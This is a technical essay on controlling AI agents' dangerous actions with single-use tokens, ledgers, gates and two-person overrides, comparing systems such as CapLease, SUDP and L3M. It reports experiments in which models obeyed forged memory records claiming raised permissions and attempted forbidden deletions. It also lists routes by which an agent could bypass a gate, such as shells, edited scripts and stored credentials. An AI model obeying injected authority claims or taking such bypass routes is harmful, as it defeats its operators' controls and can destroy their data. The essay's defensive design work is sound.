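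Relying on a model to keep the key is unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a state saved before a payment, it wrote a new reference number every time, and the simulated bank paid twice in all ten trials. The bank never paid twice in ten runs without a restore.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that the wording around a key can matter too, by showing models a valid key together with an irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the irrelevant key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models in the same family, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. It is safer for the gate to supply the key, as CapLease does, than to rely on the model to choose correctly.

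The receiving service has to store keys for long enough to cover retries. Liu and colleagues simulated a service that guaranteed to keep keys for 24 hours, and they note that after such a period the same key would not justify a retry. So if a transfer has been in the prepared state for a week, somebody needs to check the bank's records.

A key also cannot replace the ledger. Zhu and Wang explain that a key stops one service from applying the same request twice, but does not stop two requests with different keys from using the same permission. This would happen if *z₁* and *z₂* each had its own key.

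#### What counts as the same action

The ledger must detect a repeated request even when the agent writes it differently, such as "500" the first time and "500.00 USD" the second. CapLease converts each request into a standard form, using separate rules for each tool, and refuses any request it cannot interpret with certainty.

Xu and colleagues tested these rules on 324 pairs of requests with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent requests that passed as new from 13.9% to 0.9%, or about three pairs. No two different requests received the same identity, but someone has to write such rules for every dangerous tool.

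The confirmation also needs a stable identifier. If refreshing the approval page generated a new one, a single decision by the user could create two records, each with its own budget.

### CapLease against other controls

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with several other controls on 282 constructed workflows. Each workflow contained an unauthorised first action, a change to the details after approval, a request for a fresh token and a second use of the same token or grant. The results show which failures each control stops, but not how common those failures are. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an agent may take an action, but none of them counts uses of a permission.

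| Control | Unauthorised first action | Changed details | Fresh token | Same token twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of use only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
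| Authority check and server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of workflows in which the failure got through. CapLease also needs an authority check, because counting uses perfectly does not make the first use legitimate.

CapLease also passed tests of its database. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted its processes in 12,000 different schedules and found no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service honoured the key. CapLease enforced budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and still let every legitimate configuration use its whole budget, so its safety did not come from refusing everything. The ledger's steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

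These results come from a single August 2026 preprint by the people who built both the system and the workflows. The zeros are good evidence that the mechanism does what its design requires, but weaker evidence about a company's real tools, many of which may not accept idempotency keys.

#### Whether SUDP really allows a second grant

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let an agent use a password or an API credential without ever holding it. The agent proposes an exact operation, and the user reviews it on a trusted device. The device signs the operation together with a fresh random value from the custodian, the program that holds the secret. The custodian accepts that value only once, checks the signature and carries out the operation. However, the signed grant also states whether the custodian may carry out the operation once, a larger number of times or without limit.

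According to Xu and colleagues, SUDP refused a second use of the same grant but let the agent obtain a fresh grant from the same confirmation in every workflow. But SUDP as Yu and colleagues published it requires a new signature for each fresh grant, so an agent could get a second one from a single human decision only if software signed on the user's behalf. The protocol permits this, because another agent can be the signer. The 100% in the table therefore seems to reflect how Xu and colleagues connected SUDP to their confirmation step at least as much as it reflects the protocol itself.

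A user might also approve the same payment twice. If the reply is lost and a second request appears on the screen, the user may reasonably assume the first attempt failed. CapLease would not prevent this either, since a new confirmation creates a new record with its own budget. A warning that an identical payment is still in the prepared state would help more than another signature.

### When the trusted descriptions are wrong

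CapLease relies on tool descriptions, which specify, for example, whether a tool changes anything or only reads. It also relies on labels that show whether information came from the user or from outside. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a description or label is wrong, using 9,584 cases that a correct system should handle safely.

| What is wrong | Unsafe cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
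| A tool that changes something has a "read-only" label | 9,302 | 97.1% |
| Outside text has the user's authority | 9,020 | 94.1% |
| The organisation's policy is missing | 141 | 1.5% |

Signatures protect the descriptions from tampering. In a separate test, somebody altered the labels on 27 high-risk tools to make them look harmless. A system with unsigned descriptions accepted all 27, while one with authenticated descriptions refused them all. But a signature doesn't correct a description that was wrong when it was signed. If a developer labels the payment function "read-only", the request passes the authority check as harmless and the later steps proceed normally.

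### The register keeps the count

Issuing a fresh token is like ordering a spare key from the maker. Neither the key nor the lock limits how many keys exist, so the count depends on the maker's register. An issuer that records only which tokens are spent is like a maker who supplies a new key whenever a customer reports that the old one no longer turns.

CapLease has one advantage over a key register, which is that its gate checks the ledger at every use, while a lock works without any check of the maker's records. If an agent loses its token, the issuer can safely give it another, because both tokens refer to the same record and share its single use.

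The count is then only as reliable as the ledger. If an administrator restores the ledger from last night's backup, a transfer that the bank made this morning may reappear as issued, or its record may be missing altogether if the confirmation was also made today. Zheng and colleagues cite a fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, where a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored the database from a snapshot. Xu and colleagues' proof assumes that nobody returns the ledger to an earlier state.

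### What a token adds to a central record

If the ledger keeps the count, the token may be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues raise this objection and test it with a control, a server ledger that has the same records, states and idempotency keys as CapLease. The agent receives only an authenticated reference to the record, instead of a signed text that sets out the permission, and the server looks up the rest. The server ledger did as well as CapLease in every replay test. They conclude that the protection comes from durable state rather than from sending a token.

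The server ledger still uses a reference token, so the control shows only that the self-contained text is unnecessary. A company whose issuer and gate share one database can leave that text out, which reduces by one the number of formats it could implement incorrectly.

The signed text becomes useful when the issuer and the gate are separate services, because the gate can check the permission without calling the issuer. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) cites this as an advantage of tokens and proposes that they also carry instructions for reversing the action, so that a service further along the chain can undo it. Those instructions could reduce the harm from a duplicate payment, but Zhu and Wang point out that a refund doesn't show that the spending stayed within its limit.

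In ZeroGate, an approval service signs a pass for one exact action in advance, and a local gate later checks the pass and marks it as spent. Wang, of Ond Holdings, tested this with 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's cloud. With 32 workers running at once, 95% of the final checks took less than about 10 milliseconds, compared with 334 milliseconds when the worker had to ask for approval at that point. But the whole process averaged about 2 seconds instead of half a second, because each prepared pass had to wait its turn. Preparing passes early makes sense for a report that is ready hours before its release, but not for an agent that decides on its next action a moment before taking it.

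The gate has to check the record even when a pass is signed. Wang's two regional databases could both accept the same pass because neither had the other's record.

#### Moving a permission instead of copying it

Two gates that cannot contact each other can still keep to a shared limit if somebody divides it between them beforehand. Without that division, if one payment remains when the connection between them fails, both gates will make it. Zhu and Wang prove that no cleverer protocol avoids this. A gate can keep working while it is cut off only if the payments it makes were already assigned to it alone. A token for a single payment should therefore name the one gate that may accept it, so that the gate's own record is enough to prevent a second use.

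Their system treats budgets this way throughout. Every unit is always in exactly one of six conditions:

*available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued*.

This is the conservation rule for key A with more places. "Quarantined" is the place for a payment whose outcome nobody knows, which prevents an easy mistake. Suppose agents A and B may each make one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply goes missing, so the controlling program treats A as failed and returns A's unit to the budget. B spends that unit too, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although every calculation looked correct at the time.

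Zhu and Wang therefore never return a unit merely because time has passed. It stays quarantined until the receiving service proves either that the payment happened or that it did not and never can. If that proof never arrives, the unit is forfeited and nobody can spend it again, like a lost key that the maker refuses to replace. They tested the rules by running a model checker on small cases and by deliberately crashing two processes, but not with live agents.

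## Whether an agent can reach the effect without the token

A ledger counts only the requests that reach its gate. If the shop's agent can delete the orders table some other way, it doesn't need a token, and the ledger doesn't protect the table even if it counts permissions perfectly.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation as one of eight principles for designing protection. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their definition: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A token meets this requirement only on the route where a gate requires it.

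Saltzer and Schroeder explain that normal use doesn't reveal a forgotten route around the token, because people doing their ordinary work don't try improper paths. Somebody has to attempt the forbidden action to find one, as with a worn lock.

### Other routes to the same effect

Suppose that the function for deleting the orders table has a perfect gate. The agent might still have several ways round it.

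| Route | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| A second tool with the same effect | A "free up space" function that removes old tables | The same check inside that function |
| A general-purpose shell, which runs any command the agent types | A command sent straight to the database | No shell, or one that cannot reach the database |
| A standing credential | An administrator's password in a settings file | Storing the password where only the gate can read it |
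| A file that another program runs | A nightly script that the agent may edit | Approval of the script's exact contents before it runs |
| Another agent | An agent with wider permissions that does what it is asked | A rule that it may use only the first agent's permissions for that job |

None of these routes requires an attacker. If a deletion fails because the agent has no token, the agent may try the next tool that looks suitable. The edited script is the easiest route to miss, because the agent is only changing text when it makes the edit. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore treats scripts, database commands and configuration files as actions in their own right, unless a check limits what they can do.

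*CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls on agents, includes a prototype with a deliberate fault that lets an action bypass the gate. The action then takes effect immediately, although every cryptographic check on the normal route still works. The paper recommends testing which effects an agent can reach, not just which tools are listed. *Metis* (2026) adds that a gate should report which routes it covers, since tools with the same effect may pass through different checks.

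Putting the check where the routes meet is usually better than closing them one by one. All five routes in the table end at the database, so the shop could give only the gate's account the right to delete tables. This is like locking the switch instead of the door to the switchroom. This protection isn't quite complete either, because someone with access to the underlying server could erase the whole database without sending it a delete command.

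### A rule in the prompt and a check in the runtime

A developer might instead tell the model never to delete anything without a token. This rule covers every route to deletion, but it works only if the model follows it. A runtime check works either way, because it is in the program that carries out the model's calls.

Leong, an independent researcher, measured the difference in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, which appeared in August 2026. In October Leong corrected the paper and withdrew several claims, including the claim that models had recognised forged authority and then obeyed it. The figures here are from the corrected version.

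In one experiment, 15 models received instructions that gave them read-only access and forbade deletion. Their stored memory also contained a message falsely claiming the authority to order a deletion. Across 7,500 trials using 50 such messages, the models called the deletion tool 132 times (1.76%). Twelve models never called it, but GPT-4.1-mini did in 24% of its trials. These rates depend heavily on how the test lays out the conversation. In a later comparison, GPT-4.1-mini called the tool in 28.8% of trials with one layout and 5.2% with another.

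An agent can also break a written rule because other text says the rule no longer applies. Leong gave three models a read-only rule and a user's request to delete something, which the rule prohibited. When a memory record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models called the deletion tool in 53 of 150 trials. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 50 of those 53. The models never called the tool in 450 trials without that claim.

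#### Attempted and executed calls

A call that the model writes is only an attempt until the runtime executes it. In an earlier test of a token gate, with a forged record in memory, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden deletion in every trial and GPT-4.1-mini in 99.4% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The gate refused every call without a token, so none of those calls ran, but it did not make the models less likely to attempt the deletion.

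The measured rate of attempts depends on which deletion calls are counted. In 14,294 trials on 29 models, Leong found an attempt rate of 1.21% under a rule fixed beforehand, which counted only deletions that named the protected folder. Most of the other dangerous calls named the folder above it, and deleting that folder would normally remove the protected one too. Including them raises the rate to 12.9%, and counting every deletion call raises it to 20.2%.

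Leong then tested the gate on real files in a sandbox, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of the 1,350 trials, the memory records were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, and the system rejected them all before the model ran. In another 300, the record was correctly signed but contained an attacker's deletion request. In half of these, the runtime held a token for deleting files in one folder.

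| What the attacker's record requested | Trials | Attempted calls | Trials with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deletion, with no token issued | 150 | 123 | 0 |
| A folder outside the token's scope | 36 | 31 | 0 |
| A path that climbs out of the permitted folder | 36 | 21 | 0 |
| A link inside the folder that points outside it | 36 | 34 | 0 |
| Files inside the permitted folder | 42 | 41 | 31 |

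The gate followed each link to its destination before comparing it with the permitted folder, and refused all 34 calls. A simpler check that compared only the text of each path would have missed this route and allowed them all.

The zeros show that the code did what Leong wrote it to do. They do not estimate how well it would resist a determined attacker, and Leong does not claim that they do. The earlier test with 452 reused tokens similarly cannot show whether the record of used tokens would survive a restart or apply in another session.

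Even this small sandbox had a route around the gate. Three of Gemini's calls requested a code-execution tool that was not on the gate's list of dangerous tools. The sandbox returned a dummy reply and ran nothing, but if the tool had been real, nothing would have checked the calls before they reached it. In another of Leong's tests, the gate did not cover the requested action, which reached the tool in 38% of trials with GPT-4.1-mini and in all trials with GPT-4.1-nano.

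### Removing the other routes

A list of dangerous tools fails when somebody forgets to add one. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything nobody has considered stays blocked. The strictest version of the system in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) follows this principle by blocking every tool it doesn't recognise. Santos-Grueiro applies it to the fields of a call, and his gate rejects any call with a field that the policy doesn't classify.

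Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, go further. L3M is a system from Amazon for running agents, written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It makes the token part of the code that performs the action:

1. A person writes a grant, which states what the agent may do, such as edit files in one folder or fetch pages from named websites.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates one token for each permission in the grant.
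3. L3M offers the model only the tools that those tokens cover. A tool that needs a missing token is "absent rather than refused".
4. When a tool runs, its code has to pass the token to the function that reaches the files or the network. That function checks the token's scope again.

Only the module that defines a kind of token can create one. Each build of L3M runs a checker that rejects code that creates a token anywhere else or writes to a file without going through these functions. If a programmer adds a tool and forgets the gate, the tool won't compile. The agent can write its own tools, but those tools can use only the tokens the agent already has.

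An agent can use these tokens repeatedly, so L3M closes routes but does not enforce an order of steps. A designer who wanted both could make the deletion function require a single-use token as well.

#### What stays outside

L3M still depends on the compiler, the operating system and a few other programs working correctly. Its proofs cover individual checks, and Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that these checks together make the system safe. A person can also grant the agent an unrestricted shell, in which case reviewers may examine its commands but no token limits what the commands can reach. An agent allowed to read a password and publish files can also copy the password into a file and publish it.

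Closing routes also prevents useful work. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 programming and system tasks. L3M's agents succeeded on 41.7% of the tasks with a shell and no review, and on 27.0% without a shell. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, reached 59.5% with all its permission checks turned off, but L3M's developers had not yet tuned their system, so its restrictions may not explain the whole gap. The size of the drop from removing the shell is also uncertain because there were so few tasks, but a company would probably notice it. Developers will be tempted to restore the shell, as operators are tempted to keep a spare key.

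### An agent that can do every step

Suppose the shop has closed off every way to delete the orders table without the tokens. A customer's message tricks the agent into thinking the table is obsolete, so the agent collects W and then B in the usual way and deletes it. Since the agent obtained both tokens properly, it is fair to ask what they achieved.

The tokens kept the agent from deleting the table before it had a tested backup, so the shop can restore every order. Without the tokens, the same trick could have destroyed those orders for good.

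Each token showed that a condition was true, not that the table should be deleted, and the agent could make all the conditions true by itself. The last row of the table above shows the same limit in Leong's sandbox, where a valid token covered the files that the attacker wanted to delete. The models deleted files in 31 of 42 trials, and the gate worked correctly every time. When Leong repeated the test with room for longer replies, the number rose to 36.

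Trapped keys have this limit too. An operator working alone can use every key in the proper sequence and carry out the switching safely, but still cut power to a hospital ward that needs it.

An independent check therefore needs at least one step whose token the agent cannot obtain by its own actions, because only another party can release it. The supervisor's key in the earlier chain of breakers is such a step. In software, the other party has to meet three conditions:

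- *The agent cannot act as the approver.* If approval means clicking a link in an email, an agent that can read the mailbox can approve its own request.
- *The approver sees the real action.* The gate should show which table will go and how many rows it has, because the agent's explanation may be wrong.
- *The approver is free to refuse.* A program that checks the same conditions again adds reliability but no judgement.

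*PolicyGuide* (2026) meets only part of this. Its runtime blocks every tool that changes data until a separate guide, outside the agent's control, decides that the company's conditions are met. The guide relies on facts that tools have confirmed, and on the user's consent where the policy requires it. But its instructions bar it from adding conditions, so it would allow a foolish deletion that satisfied the written policy.

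L3M uses a second model to review irreversible calls that no token limits. The agent can defend a call that the reviewer considers unsafe, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree. In tests by Eisenach and colleagues, the reviewer accepted about two thirds of shell commands at first. When it objected and the argument went to a second round, it accepted the command about nine times in ten. The reviewer may have been too cautious at first, or the agents may have been persuasive. The tests used ordinary tasks rather than attacks, so it isn't possible to tell which. Only 2.4% of the reviewed calls would have reached a person, which would greatly reduce the work for people but leave most of the decisions to the two models. Eisenach and colleagues call the review an extra defence, not a boundary.

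### What an override should look like

A strict scheme will sometimes block necessary work, as when the shop's agent crashed while holding B and left writes disabled. An administrator's password that bypasses the gate is a quick solution, but it opens every route at once, and someone will eventually save it where an agent can read it.

National Grid's two-person rule is a better model. The idea is also an old one in computing. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file that can change only if two users agree, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems Saltzer 1975*, a summary of their paper, condenses the principle to "When possible, require two keys." For the crashed agent, an override could work like this:

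1. An engineer requests one action, which is to return B to the backup gate. The agent may raise the alarm but cannot approve anything.
2. The gate sends two people the same description of that action and of the current state. It takes the details from the database and the table of tokens, not from the agent.
3. Each person checks separately whether the old orders table still exists. If the agent had already deleted it, returning B would let writes resume with nowhere to put the orders.
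4. Each person signs that exact description with a credential that no agent can reach. If the state changes before both have signed, the signatures no longer count. L3M has a similar rule for build scripts, where a person approves the exact text and any later edit cancels the approval.
5. The gate issues a new fencing number, so that a late request from the crashed agent will fail, and then returns B. The second person watches the result.

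The override works once, expires within minutes and leaves every other condition in force. If one of the two people doesn't answer, the override should fail. The shop may then lose a night's sales, but it keeps its records. When L3M runs unattended, it also rejects by default any call that a person would have had to decide.

Requiring two signatures adds little protection if people sign without checking the request, which becomes likely when requests arrive all day. If the shop needs this override every week, it should find out why the agent keeps crashing.
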